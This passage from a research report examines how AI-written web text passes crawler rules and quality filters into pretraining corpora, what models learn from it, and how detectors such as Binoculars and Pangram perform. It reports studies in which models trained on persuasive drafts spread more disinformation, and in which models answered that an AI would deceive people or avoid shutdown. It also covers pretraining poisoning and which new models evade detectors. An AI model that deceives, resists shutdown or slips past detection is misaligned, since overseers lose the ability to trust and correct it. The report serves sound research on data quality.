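The two studies' figures nearly match when we count results instead of searches. The 2,470 AI-written sites appeared an average of 6.1 times each, and the 15,699 other sites that He and Govindan could classify appeared 6.0 times. AI-written sites therefore accounted for about 14 percent of the results that led to a classified site. The match is this close partly by luck, because the studies used different search engines and detectors, and one judged whole sites while the other judged single articles.

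The studies disagree more about whether search engines demote AI text. On Bing, the median rank was 12 for AI-written sites and 11 for the others, so any demotion was slight. On Google, only 7 percent of the articles in first place were AI-generated, half the overall rate. Graphite also compared one AI-generated page with one human-written page for each search phrase that had both, and the human-written page tended to rank higher.

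Google's preference for human-written articles may be stronger than these percentages suggest. In a separate test, Graphite's detector wrongly flagged 4.2 percent of human-written articles and missed 0.6 percent of AI-generated ones. Correcting for those errors lowers the AI share from 14 to about 10 percent overall, and from 7 to about 3 percent among first-place results. AI-written sites may rank lower for reasons other than Google recognising AI text. They tend to be newer and probably have fewer links, and Graphite acknowledges that it is hard to isolate one cause of a page's rank.

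Graphite also estimates that about half of new articles are AI-generated, but comparing that figure with the 14 percent in Google's results exaggerates how much Google demotes AI articles. Those results include many articles from before ChatGPT, so the AI share would be well below half even if Google ignored whether AI wrote an article.

### How Common Crawl chooses pages

Common Crawl finds some new pages through sitemaps, the lists of pages that websites provide for crawlers. In 2018, it took new addresses from the sitemaps and news feeds of sites within the 60 million highest-ranking domains. A content farm whose domain ranks high enough can easily supply Common Crawl with new addresses by using software that adds every new article to its sitemap.

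The crawler ranks sites mainly by harmonic centrality. Common Crawl's *cc webgraph statistics* defines a site's score as the sum of 1/*d* over all other sites, where *d* is the number of links on the shortest path between the two. A site one link away adds 1 to the score, and a site two links away adds a half.

Suppose the only link to the aquarium site comes from a hub that 10,000 other sites link to. The hub adds 1, and the 10,000 others add a half each, for a total of 5,001. Links from 50 blogs that no other site links to would add only 50.

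Harmonic centrality also limits what content farms can gain by linking their own sites together. If the 18 sites with a shared advertising ID all linked to one another, each would gain at most 17 points. Common Crawl notes that this measure is harder to manipulate this way than PageRank, which the crawler also uses.

Publishers can now check their Common Crawl rankings with a free tool in which a marketing consultant has indexed about 18 million domains (Burns, 2026, *How SEOs Are Using Common Crawl's Web Graph Data*). Burns, who works for Common Crawl, explains that its crawler visits sites with higher scores more often, so they appear in more of the monthly archives. He concludes that they also have more influence on training data, but this is true only if the developer keeps copies from different months, as FineWeb does. A page saved every month for a year could then appear twelve times.

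This preference for well-linked sites keeps out relatively little AI text. Visokay and colleagues estimate that in August 2026, the most linked tier of sites had 0.001 percent of the domains but 2.7 percent of the pages, so a typical domain in that tier has far more pages in the archive than a small business does. But small sites are so numerous that the archive's share of AI text is still close to theirs. An estimated 23.6 percent of pages contained AI text, and the figure would have been 27.5 percent if every page had come from the least linked tier. By this rough measure, better-linked sites lower the AI share by only about four points, although the comparison leaves out pages that the crawler never found.

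Other rules work against large sites. The crawler obeys robots.txt, the file where a site's owner says what crawlers may copy, and it limits how often it contacts any one server. Common Crawl says that highly ranked domains therefore tend to be underrepresented. According to *ClueWeb22* (2022), Common Crawl has also, since 2021, taken at most 25 million addresses per domain and 150,000 per host (one named part of a domain, such as its blog). The largest of the 18 linked content-farm sites has 26,316 posts, so these limits would not affect it.

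None of these rules depends on the quality of the text. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (Ostendorff, 2026) found almost no correlation (−0.08) across 5.7 million hosts between how completely Common Crawl had saved a host and the share of its saved pages that passed a strict quality filter. Assuming that a host's missing pages resemble its saved ones, Ostendorff estimates that each crawl leaves out tens of millions of pages that would pass the filter, many of them from news publishers and scholarly archives. If the estimate is right, Common Crawl is short of pages from the kinds of publishers that seem to use relatively little AI.

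Ostendorff suggests sampling about three pages from each host, scoring them with a quality classifier, and saving more pages from the hosts that score well. In his simulations, this collected up to 7.8 times as many high-quality pages as saving the same number from every host. The method works because pages on the same host tend to get similar scores. But if the classifier preferred AI-like text, AI-written sites would be more likely to enter the archive, as well as more likely to pass the filter afterwards.

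### Language, repetition and duplicates

Even simple filters may raise the share of AI text. FineWeb keeps only English text, and AI text is more common on English pages. By Visokay and colleagues' estimates for August 2026, a language filter alone would raise the AI share from about 24 percent to between 28 and 33 percent, depending on how many pages that mix English with another language pass the filter. Removing very short pages would probably raise the share further, because AI text is more common on long pages.

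Developers then apply rules about form. He and Govindan used the rules from Dolma, a public corpus. These rules remove lines that do not end in punctuation and reject pages with heavy repetition, few ordinary English words, or too many lines that begin with bullet points. About 85 percent of the English pages with at least 200 tokens in their Common Crawl sample passed. A chatbot's article usually has complete, correctly punctuated sentences, so it should pass more easily than a hastily typed forum post, though the bullet-point rule could catch some chatbot answers. Some of the nonsense pages in Zhang and colleagues' tests also passed similar rules.

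Duplicate filters may also favour AI text, because a chatbot's rewordings are harder to catch than exact copies. GneissWeb, a corpus built from FineWeb, keeps only the first copy of any repeated passage longer than 50 tokens. A newspaper story that twenty sites reprint word for word therefore appears in it roughly once.

No one seems to have tested duplicate filters on a large collection of AI rewrites, and He and Govindan did not compare AI-written with human-written pages at this stage. The effect of the language filter is the most certain because it follows from estimates of how much AI text there is in each language, although those estimates contain errors.

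### Do quality classifiers prefer AI-like text?

Language models wrote or chose many of the examples that quality classifiers learn from. DCLM-Baseline, another public corpus, used a classifier that judges a page from its words and short phrases. The classifier's examples of good text came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and answers mostly written by language models, and from popular posts on a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. Its examples of ordinary text came from the web.

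GneissWeb combines this classifier with one of its own, which depends even more on AI text. The second classifier was trained on 200,000 good documents, 190,000 of them written by the language model Mixtral, and 200,000 poor ones. A larger version of Mixtral chose the poor documents and the other 10,000 good ones from the web. A classifier could do well on these examples simply by learning to recognise Mixtral's style.

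FineWeb-Edu's makers instead had Llama 3 score web pages for educational value, then trained a much smaller model to predict the scores. Meta trained a similar classifier for Llama 3 using scores from Llama 2, but according to *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data* (2025), it has not released the training details. A model that judges text may give higher scores to text like its own, but not necessarily, because the pages it scored came from the web.

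The idea that these filters favour AI-generated text is therefore a hypothesis. In the closest direct test, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had a language model rewrite web pages in the style of Wikipedia. The average score on FineWeb-Edu's 0-to-5 scale rose from 1.19 to 1.49. Scores from two Nvidia classifiers rose more, from about 1.2 to 1.6. In a separate test of FineWeb-Edu's classifier, average scores rose in all 26 subject areas.

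The researchers also asked students to score 100 documents using the same instructions as the Llama model that had supplied the training scores. The students' scores were 0.77 points lower on average, which suggests that some of the overscoring comes from that model. But the researchers chose documents whose classifier scores had changed most after rewriting, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary pages.

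By a rough calculation, such an advantage could raise the AI-written share of a collection from 30 percent before filtering to about 42 percent afterwards. FineWeb-Edu keeps about 9 percent of FineWeb's text, and rewriting moved about 6 percent of pages from rejected to accepted. If AI-written pages had the same advantage, the filter would accept up to 15 percent of them, compared with 9 percent of human-written pages.

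The experiment cannot show that AI-written pages have this advantage, because the language model that rewrote the pages also gave them the structure and tone of an encyclopedia. A human editor who rewrote them in the same style might have raised the scores just as much. A typical AI-written sales page is also very unlike a Wikipedia article.

*Gaperon* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers hid questions from two well-known AI tests, one of general knowledge and one of school mathematics, in a large collection of documents. DCLM's classifier ranked every question in the top 5 percent, so a developer who kept only that 5 percent would make the questions 20 times as common. The questions resemble the OpenHermes instructions among the classifier's examples, which supports the idea that a classifier favours text similar to its examples. But people wrote many such test questions,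 so the result doesn't show whether the classifier favours AI-written text in particular.

Tripto, Zhang and colleagues (*One Model Is Not a Crowd*, 2026) used 35 language models to generate comments on YouTube videos, and found that the comments remained usable after the kind of filtering used for pretraining corpora. This shows that AI text can pass such filters, but not that it passes more often than human text.

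Classifiers also differ so much that there may be no kind of text they all favor. Ostendorff found that DCLM's classifier gave the median non-English host a score of 0.29 and the median English host 0.0005, although its makers designed it for English. One of Nvidia's classifiers scored English hosts higher. A publisher's text could therefore score well on one developer's filter and badly on another's.

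A better test would run the common classifiers on human-written and AI-written pages that are otherwise alike, to see whether the AI-written pages pass more often. The human-written sites that He and Govindan used to train their detector, and the AI-written copies of those sites, would be suitable. Some of the AI-written pages should come from the models publishers use now, because a preference for Mixtral's style may not extend to newer models.

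Filtering affects a corpus in ways that a program can detect. *Measuring Bias of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Bias Propagation Through Training* (2024) examined three corpora that different groups had built from Common Crawl with similar filters. A program could tell which corpus a passage came from 74.8 percent of the time, compared with 33.3 percent for guessing. The differences were still detectable after the researchers rewrote passages and removed their formatting.

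### What developers disclose

The 2024 FineWeb paper counted phrases that ChatGPT often uses, such as "delve" and "as a large language model", to look for signs of AI text in its corpus. The phrases were about equally common in each crawl until early 2023, then became much more common. Small models trained on the recent crawls did not seem to do worse on standard tests. The count shows a trend but doesn't measure the share of AI text, because people also write "delve" and much of ChatGPT's output contains none of these phrases.

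Developers of leading commercial models disclose much less. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude 4 says the company used public web data up to March 2025, along with data from other companies, contractors, some users and its own models. It mentions removing duplicates and classifying text, but does not give the size of each source or describe the filters in detail. *GneissWeb* notes that the training datasets of Llama 3 and Mixtral are also unavailable, even though anyone can download the models.

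Most developers probably still rely on Common Crawl to some extent. Burns cites a 2024 Mozilla Foundation report that found 64 percent of 47 language models had used at least one filtered version of it. That report predates the newest models, and a company with its own crawler may choose pages quite differently.

DeepSeek and the developers of JoyAI-LLM Flash have been more specific about their web data, but neither gave the share of AI text that remained after filtering.

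Developers also add AI text on purpose. Nvidia's Nemotron-CC corpus has 6.3 trillion tokens, and a language model produced about 1.9 trillion of them by rephrasing web pages. Nvidia chose the model and the prompts for that part, but the text publishers post can still influence it because the model rephrases their pages.

Outsiders therefore cannot fill in most of the formula for the leading commercial models. They can estimate how many AI pages Common Crawl contains, but not how many pass a company's filters or how often the company trains on each one. Public corpora are easier to study, but Ostendorff notes that their makers usually publish only the pages they kept. To learn whether a filter favours AI text, a researcher would need to recover the rejected pages from the original crawl and run the filter again.

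## What do models learn from text selected in these ways?

Text that gets through a developer's filters could change a new model's style, the topics it writes about, the factual claims it repeats, or the values and personality it displays. Experiments on small models suggest that all four effects are possible, but none of these experiments shows how much publishers' choices have changed the models people use today.

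### How AI text on the web differs from human text

Dolezal and colleagues used their samples of pages new to the Internet Archive to test six common beliefs about AI text. For each of 33 months, they compared the detector's overall AI score with a measure of the pages' content. They also asked roughly 300 US adults per belief whether they agreed with it.

| Belief about the web as AI text spreads | Adults who agreed | Correlation with AI score | Supported? |
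|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas become less varied | 60.9% | 0.47 | Yes |
| Tone becomes more positive | 72.0% | 0.56 | Yes |
| False statements become more common | 75.1% | −0.19 | No |
| Pages link less to outside sources | 69.9% | −0.12 | No |
| Text becomes longer and emptier | 60.7% | −0.02 | No |
| Writing style becomes more uniform | 83.0% | 0.24 | No |

To measure variety, a program turned each page into a list of numbers representing its meaning and compared pages in pairs. On a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means the same meaning, the average similarity was 0.070 for AI pages and 0.053 for other pages. AI pages were therefore a third more alike, but two picked at random still had little in common. Tone differed much more, with average positivity scores of 0.70 for AI pages and 0.34 for the others.

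Publishers may cause part of both gaps. Sites that consist mostly of AI text are more often commercial, and sales pages tend to be cheerful whether a person or a model writes them. Dolezal and colleagues did not compare pages of the same type. The models probably contribute too, because *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis* (2026) cites several earlier studies that also found AI text more positive and less varied in sentence length than human text.

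The four negative results are weak evidence that nothing changed. With 33 months of data, a correlation has to exceed about 0.34 to be statistically significant, so the 0.24 correlation for style is inconclusive. The accuracy test was also small. Fifty people checked claims from five pages each, so it covered at most 250 pages, or fewer than eight a month. The two positive results have a different weakness. The AI share rose over the period, so anything else that changed steadily after 2022 would also correlate with it.

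Bestvater and colleagues counted particular habits of AI writing on pages published after ChatGPT's release. Their list of stock words includes "delve", "tapestry" and "testament", but also ordinary words such as "key" and "significant".

| Uses per 10,000 words | Early 2023 | Late 2023 | Early 2025 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Em dashes | 5.8 | 4.2 | 6.3 | 11.2 |
| Oxford commas | 34.0 | 42.6 | 48.4 | 55.5 |
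| Stock words | 11.9 | 21.4 | 24.8 | 26.0 |
| "Not just X, it's Y" | 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 2.4 |

Between early 2023 and early 2026, the use of em dashes roughly doubled, stock words more than doubled, and "not just X, it's Y" nearly tripled. The early 2023 figures probably come from few pages, since hardly anything in those crawls was new enough to count. From late 2023 to early 2026, stock words and "not just X, it's Y" grew by only about a quarter, while em dashes grew more than two and a half times. The timing suggests that the typical AI style changes as new models appear or as publishers learn to remove the best-known signs.

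Human writing edited by AI differs in style from text written entirely by AI. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) finds that text written entirely by AI has an unusually varied vocabulary and less predictable wording. AI editing barely increased the variety of words and made the wording slightly more predictable. Its main effect was to lower the proportion of content words, such as nouns and verbs, relative to function words, such as "the" and "of". A model trained on edited pages could therefore learn different habits from one trained on generated pages, though many studies of the web count the two together.

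### Training on popular posts

*LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (Xing, Hong et al., 2025) tested what happens when a model trains on the posts that social media users engage with most. The study drew on one million public posts from Twitter (now X), written between 2021 and 2023. The "junk" posts had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes. The comparison posts had more than 100 tokens and no interactions.

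They based a second pair of datasets on quality. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini model labelled posts as junk if they were superficial or used clickbait and exaggeration. Its labels matched those of human judges 76 percent of the time.

Xing and colleagues then further trained four existing models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 8 billion parameters, on these posts. Afterwards, they gave every model the same brief instruction tuning, which teaches a model to answer requests. The table gives the results for Meta's Llama 3 8B on scales from 0 to 100.

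| Test | Original model | Long, ignored posts | Short, popular posts | High-quality posts | Low-quality posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions, with reasoning | 77.2 | 72.1 | 57.2 | 76.6 | 67.7 |
| Using long texts | 93.9 | 89.7 | 71.0 | 93.8 | 86.2 |
| Risk of obeying harmful requests | 61.4 | 68.0 | 88.8 | 83.8 | 84.4 |
| Narcissism | 33.5 | 21.9 | 47.0 | 24.2 | 20.9 |
| Psychopathy | 2.2 | 39.7 | 75.7 | 25.8 | 46.1 |

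Training on short, popular posts damaged models more than training on low-quality ones. To find out whether length or popularity was responsible, Xing and colleagues varied one at a time. Popular posts lowered the reasoning score by 16.6 points compared with ignored posts, while short posts lowered it by 10.0 points compared with long ones. Short posts did more harm to safety, raising the risk of obeying harmful requests by 28.6 points, compared with 6.4 for popular posts.

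The popularity result is especially relevant to publishers paid by the view, because real readers selected the posts. But the researchers did not check for AI text, and most of the posts probably came from people. Popular posts may also differ from ignored ones in topic and author, so the test doesn't show which difference caused the harm.

The harm depended on how much of the training data was junk. When short, popular posts made up one fifth of the data and long, ignored ones made up the rest, Llama scored 71.2 on reasoning, less than a point below the model trained without junk. Its overall score on long texts did not change. But with half junk, the long-text score fell from 89.7 to 80, and the risk of obeying harmful requests rose from 68 to 89. A pretraining corpus mixes many more sources, so the scores for pure junk are a poor guide to the harm junk would do to a real model.

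The personality scores are the least convincing part of the study. Training on long posts that nobody liked raised the psychopathy score from 2.2 to 39.7, and training on popular posts instead raised it further by about the same amount. The score also didn't rise steadily with the share of junk. A half-junk mixture produced a score of 29.4, lower than the 39.7 with no junk.

### Training on what an audience prefers

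In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied a form of selection closer to the one publishers make. They used two models with 8 billion parameters each, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Meta's Llama 3.1. Each model wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from politicians' biographies, and social media posts from news articles.

For each product, politician or article, the model wrote two drafts. GPT-4o-mini simulated twenty readers with different personalities, who each chose one draft. El and Zou then trained the model on the majority's choice, which is close to one round of the selection loop described earlier. The trained models beat the original models in 50 to 56 percent of contests judged by simulated readers.

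Another model, GPT-4o, checked 1,024 new texts per task for harmful content, with these results:

| Share of texts with the problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresents the product | 0.9% | 1.4% | 2.3% | 2.4% |
| Campaign: populist rhetoric | 26.7% | 30.0% | 23.0% | 24.5% |
| Campaign: disinformation | 5.7% | 7.0% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.7% | 4.0% | 7.8% | 6.6% |
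| Social media: encourages unsafe behaviour | 1.6% | 1.7% | 1.0% | 1.2% |

Nine of the ten rates rose, even though the instructions told the models to stay truthful. El and Zou also tried a version of the training that taught the model to predict the readers' comments. One model trained this way described a watch case as silicone, although the product description never mentioned the material.

Many of the increases are small in absolute terms. Qwen misrepresented about 9 of the 1,024 products before training and about 15 afterwards. The study's most striking figure, a 188.6 percent rise in disinformation on social media, is an increase from 1.7 to 4.8 percent in the version with readers' comments. Llama's rate fell in the same task.

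El and Zou compared the trained models with the originals rather than with models trained on randomly chosen drafts. Some of the increase in misrepresentation may therefore come from training a model on its own output, regardless of which drafts readers prefer. Qwen's results make this more plausible, because its misrepresentation rose even though it barely improved at winning sales.

The simulated readers' preferences somewhat matched those of real people, who chose pitches from the version trained on readers' comments over pitches from the original Llama in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56 percent. The experiment is good evidence that selecting persuasive text can make a model more persuasive, and moderate evidence that it makes the model less honest.

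### Loops that start from different kinds of text

A model's output can also drift when nobody selects it. In *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025) ran loops of 20 generations on posts from Twitter and Reddit and on paragraphs from Wikipedia. In each generation, they trained a fresh model with 1 to 2 billion parameters on 4,000 texts from a growing pool, then added some of its output to the pool along with new human text.

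On one Twitter collection, quality and variety barely changed when AI text made up a sixteenth of each addition. They fell noticeably at an eighth and further at a quarter, and the losses levelled off once AI text made up about half. Results differed in the other collections, two of which showed only small losses.

To find out why, the researchers divided four of the collections into 800 groups of similar texts and ran two loops on each group. Groups with more varied wording tended to lose more quality and variety, while groups with better writing lost less. Groups covering more varied subjects also kept more of their quality. These are correlations between groups, but their direction was mostly the same across the collections.

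In another set of loops, each model learned from Twitter, Reddit and Wikipedia together and wrote text for all three. The researchers found 21 statistically significant links between a property of the human text and a later loss, but only three linked a property of one source's text to a loss in another's. If large models behave similarly, thousands of promotional aquarium articles would mainly change how a model writes aquarium articles, with little effect on its encyclopedia entries.

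Political slant also shifted when Kovač and colleagues started loops from different mixtures of left-wing and right-wing tweets by US senators. Strongly partisan collections became more moderate as neutral tweets gradually replaced extreme ones. But a moderately left-wing collection moved further left, and a moderately right-wing one ended up slightly left of centre. These shifts happened without anyone choosing among the outputs, so a developer who finds a political shift in a new model can't assume that publishers caused it.

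### Style, topics, facts and values

No experiment appears to isolate the effect of publishers' selection at web scale. Researchers would need to train two large models on the same data, except that one set would include the drafts publishers kept and the other would include drafts picked at random. But researchers mostly can't get the drafts that publishers discarded.

The largest test on real web data is the *FineWeb* comparison mentioned earlier. Hugging Face trained 192 small models, two for each Common Crawl archive, and those trained on recent archives did not seem to do worse on standard tests. Hugging Face could not explain why some archives produced better models than others, and warned that much larger training runs might give different results. The tests measured knowledge and reasoning, so they would have missed a change in tone or a new habit of recommending products.

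The evidence is strongest for style. Xing and colleagues found that their models often gave answers without reasoning, as short posts do. The model trained on short, popular posts gave no reasoning in 84 percent of its wrong answers. Still, no one has traced a particular habit, such as using em dashes, from AI text on the web into a newer model, and developers' own training could also have produced such a habit.

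The evidence that selection shifts a model's mix of topics is good in small loops but limited beyond them. In the GPT-2 experiment described earlier, selecting text about sport raised sport's share of the output to more than 90 percent. But chatbot users normally choose the topic, so a skewed mix would probably show up in smaller details, such as which remedies or brands the model mentions first.

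There is good evidence that models can pick up factual claims and opinions about companies during pretraining, but only weak evidence that these persist in finished chatbots. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* pretrained models with up to 1.3 billion parameters on web text that included a tiny amount of material favouring one of two rival companies. It then measured how often each model rated a statement favouring that company as more likely than the same statement about its rival. For the largest model, this rose from 52.5 to 71.5 percent, but the 19-point difference shrank to about 3 points after instruction tuning.

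The best large experiment on values and persona is *Alignment Pretraining*, though it did not involve selection by publishers. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens, varying what the text said about AI systems. They then asked each model what an AI would do in thousands of risky situations. Each question had two possible answers, one of which was misaligned, meaning that the AI would deceive people, avoid being shut down or otherwise act against its developers' wishes.

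| Training text | Misaligned answers, main questions | Misaligned answers, separate questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% added text on badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% added text on well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

For each main question, almost 3,000 of the added documents described a similar situation, so some improvement on those questions is unsurprising. Stories about well-behaved AI also helped on the separate questions, which had no matching documents, but stories about badly behaved AI made no difference there. The results show that what people write about AI can affect how a model expects an AI to act. Most content farms and shops write about other things, and the study doesn't show that their sales pages would make a model greedy or dishonest.

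*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026), which looks at values of another kind, reports that bias grew in language models trained on synthetic text. Its experiments were based on biographies of men and women in 28 professions. As in the loops of Kovač and colleagues, the synthetic text came straight from models, and no publisher had selected it. The evidence that publishers' selection changes a model's values is therefore weak and comes mainly from El and Zou's campaign statements.

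### Does accumulated human text prevent the drift?

Critics of the research on model collapse point out that developers keep their old data, so a new model is never trained only on the latest AI output.

Keeping older text in the training data slows the drift a lot. In the earlier example of promotional text, users who chose between two drafts raised the promotional share from 20 to 88 percent in ten rounds, with each new model training only on the latest kept drafts. Suppose instead that developers start with a pool of human text and, each round, add a batch of kept drafts the same size as the original pool, without discarding anything. After ten rounds, the promotional share of the pool is only about 33 percent, and it takes about 100 rounds to reach half.

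The drift slows because each batch is a smaller part of the pool than the one before, but it stops only if new human text keeps arriving too. If half of every batch is new human text, the pool slowly approaches 26.5 percent, the same level as in a loop that discards old data and in which half of each round's data is human. Keeping old data therefore slows the drift, but the balance between new human text and new AI text determines the level the pool approaches.

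Kovač and colleagues trained models in loops that kept old data and added human text every round, yet quality and variety still fell in some loops. Zhang and colleagues proved that models settle when given enough real data, but this doesn't rule out such losses, because models can settle at a point that differs from human writing.

Human data may also be biased. *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026) shows that the long-run result depends on how fast the model can learn, how much real data each round includes, and how quickly bias in the data is corrected. If the bias shrinks slowly, adding more of the same data presumably helps little.

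### Does it matter that developers add AI text themselves?

Developers deliberately train on large amounts of AI text, which suggests that such text isn't harmful in itself. DatologyAI, a company that prepares training data, says its method of rephrasing web documents produces much better results than existing public datasets. It has a commercial interest in the claim, but other researchers have ruled out one simple explanation for such gains, that the rephrased documents contain passages from the tests used to judge models. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) found that, even in the worst case, only 5,991 of about 10.5 million documents shared a ten-word sequence with a test.

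A developer can compare several prompts for generating training text and keep the one that produces the best model. A content farm doesn't run this test and has no reason to, so good results from the developer's text don't show that the farm's text is harmless.

Rephrasing doesn't necessarily remove a publisher's influence either. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* reports that, in its tests, about two thirds of the misleading claims remained after a model rewrote the text. Rewriting the aquarium owner's article might improve its grammar and structure while keeping the advice to buy a filter.

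### Does later training override pretraining?

Chatbots go through a lot of further training after pretraining, and in some experiments this removed most of what the models had learned from slanted text. Instruction tuning cut the preference for one company from 19 points to about 3, even though it used general chat and safety examples that did not target that preference. Larger models also kept less of the slant. The smallest retained about 40 percent of it, and the two largest retained less than 15 percent. If that trend continues, slight commercial slants may largely disappear from the biggest models.

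Other effects lasted longer. Tice and colleagues gave all their models the same further training, including 150,000 safety examples, and told them to be helpful, honest and harmless. Afterwards, the model that had read about well-behaved AI gave misaligned answers 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary web text. Even the model that had read about badly behaved AI gave fewer misaligned answers than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model familiar with bad behaviour may be easier to train away from it.

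Xing and colleagues tried to repair the Llama model trained on short, popular posts. They increased the instruction tuning from 5,000 to 50,000 examples, which contained almost five times as many tokens as the posts. The model improved but remained 17.3 points below the original on reasoning and 9 points below it on long texts.

These results may differ because the studies used different amounts of text. The material favouring one company made up at most a thousandth of the training data, while Tice and colleagues added about ten times that share and Xing and colleagues trained only on tweets for a while. The studies also measured different traits in different models, which may also explain the difference.

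None of the three studies used the large-scale reinforcement learning that leading developers now rely on. Such training could erase more of what models learned in pretraining, especially where developers can check answers automatically, as in mathematics and programming. It is harder to check whether a reader needs a new aquarium filter, so a slant in that kind of advice is more likely to survive.

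## How could a developer detect the skew?

A developer who suspects that publishers have skewed a training corpus needs to find out which texts are AI-written and what their publishers were selecting for. Most existing tools help only with the first task. A detector might correctly flag the aquarium owner's article as AI-written, but it would also flag the draft he rejected, which told readers to wait.

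### How detectors recognise AI text

Binoculars, the detector that He and Govindan used, measures how predictable a text is. A language model gives each possible next word a probability, and a word's surprisal is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. A word with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of about 0.7, and a word with a probability of 1/100 has a surprisal of about 4.6. AI text tends to have low average surprisal because language models mostly write words to which other models also assign high probabilities.

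An odd prompt can make even AI text surprising, so Binoculars uses two related models and divides the text's average surprisal by a baseline. The baseline is the average surprisal, under one model, of the words the other model would predict at the same points. An AI-written article on an ordinary subject might score 1.8/2.0 = 0.9, and one on a stranger subject 2.7/3.0 = 0.9. Human writing usually scores higher. When He and Govindan judged single pages, they counted those scoring below 0.902 as AI-written.

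Pangram is a classifier trained on examples of human and AI text. The free version, open Pangram, is a small Llama model further trained to sort English text into human, AI-edited and AI-generated. Such a classifier can learn any pattern that separates its examples, including patterns unrelated to predictability. Visokay and colleagues found that Binoculars and open Pangram both caught 72 percent of fully AI-generated English text. Open Pangram also caught 94.2 percent of essays and scientific texts that people had written with a model, while Binoculars caught only 34.1 percent.

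A trained detector does best on text like its training examples. Visokay and colleagues found that Open Pangram caught 89.9 percent of fully AI-generated English text when their test included a collection related to its training data, and 72.5 percent when they left that collection out. A developer should test a detector on text from models and publishers absent from its training data.

The two detectors make different mistakes on human text. Of 1.77 million English pages from before 2022, both detectors flagged 5,278, close to the 5,422 expected if their errors were unrelated. A developer who removed only pages that both flagged would lose about 0.3 percent of human pages. But this rule would keep any AI text that either detector missed, and Binoculars now misses a lot.

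### Newer models and the cost of detection

He and Govindan first tested their method in 2025, when it caught nearly all the sites they had made with Wix's AI tool. It missed all 67 sites they made in September 2026, after Wix had changed the tool. The median Binoculars score had risen from 0.86 to a human-like 0.97. They also made seven sites with each of nine models released in 2026.

| Source of the AI-written sites | Share missed when using Binoculars |
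|---|---|
| Wix, April 2025 | 2.2% |
| Wix, September 2026 | 100% |
| GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Kimi K3 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 86% |
| MiniMax M2.5, GLM-5, DeepSeek V3.2 | 0 to 29%, depending on the model |

The best of the other detectors tested on the new Wix sites still missed 43 percent. Seven sites per model is a small sample, but chance is unlikely to explain why no sites were detected for five models. A developer who filtered a corpus with Binoculars would remove much of the text from older models and keep most of the text from the newest ones. Publishers who had upgraded their tools would then supply a larger share of the remaining AI text.

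The commercial version of Pangram did far better. He and Govindan ran it on 660 posts from the new Wix sites and 660 human-written pages from 2014, and it classified all 1,320 correctly. Because it made no errors on the 660 human pages, its true false-positive rate on such pages is probably below about 0.5 percent. In a larger test by Visokay and colleagues, the commercial Pangram 4 flagged only 2 of 20,100 pages from before 2022, while open Pangram flagged 1,593 of them.

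Pangram misses some AI text despite its perfect score on Wix posts. Pangram 4 missed 29 percent of the AI text in Visokay and colleagues' non-English collection, and in the audit described earlier, Allaham and Diakopoulos found a similar miss rate on sites that journalists had identified as AI-written.

The small test cost about $100, or 7.6 cents a page. According to an estimate by He and Govindan, classifying 100,000 sites from 15 pages each would cost over $100,000 with Pangram and about $300 with Binoculars on a rented graphics processor. At those rates, scoring all 2.14 billion pages in Common Crawl's August 2026 archive would cost about $160 million with Pangram and $430,000 with Binoculars.

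A large developer would not have to pay that much. It could score only the pages that passed its other filters, or a sample from each site. It could also train its own classifier, since most of Pangram's cost here is what the commercial service charges. Visokay and colleagues found that open Pangram processed about three times as many texts per second as Binoculars. A developer can generate as many training examples as it likes from its own models, though it would need to keep adding examples from other developers' models.

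### Screening a corpus as a whole

A developer may not need to know who wrote each page if it can tell that a batch of text looks unlike human writing. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a score for whole collections that combines the variety of words, how quickly rare phrases drop off, and how much the text's predictability varies across three small language models. The researchers expect AI text to have a narrower vocabulary, fewer rare phrases and less variation between the models.

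The score compares these statistics with their values in text from before generative AI became common. If *f* is the list of three values for the new collection, *μ* their averages in the older text and Σ a table of how they vary together, the score is

*s* = √((*f* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*f* − *μ*)).

If the three statistics were unrelated and lay 1, 2 and 2 standard deviations from their averages, the score would be √(1 + 4 + 4) = 3. The table Σ adjusts the score so that two statistics that usually change together do not count twice.

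The results so far come from tiny experiments. The score ranked collections well by how much repetitive text, handwritten by the researchers, they contained (a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 is perfect), but word variety alone did slightly better, at 0.97. With text from four small language models, a randomly chosen AI document scored higher than a randomly chosen human one 81 to 97 percent of the time. Each comparison used only 12 documents of each kind, and Myakala and colleagues have not compared the score with Binoculars.

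The threshold also has to be set carefully. A threshold based on 15 reference documents, with a target of 5 percent false alarms, wrongly flagged 21 percent of legal, clinical and encyclopedic collections. Using a separate set of 100 documents lowered the rate to between 4 and 7 percent in every subject, although most of these test documents came from templates.

Running the three small models is the slowest part of the screening. On one processor core, screening a billion tokens would take roughly 3,700 to 7,000 hours. Using the models only on borderline batches would cut that time by about 62 percent, and graphics processors would presumably cut it by much more.

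SynthSentry checks for the loss of variety associated with model collapse, so it could miss varied articles that share a sales message. Even with a high score, a developer could not tell what the publishers wanted.

### Watermarks

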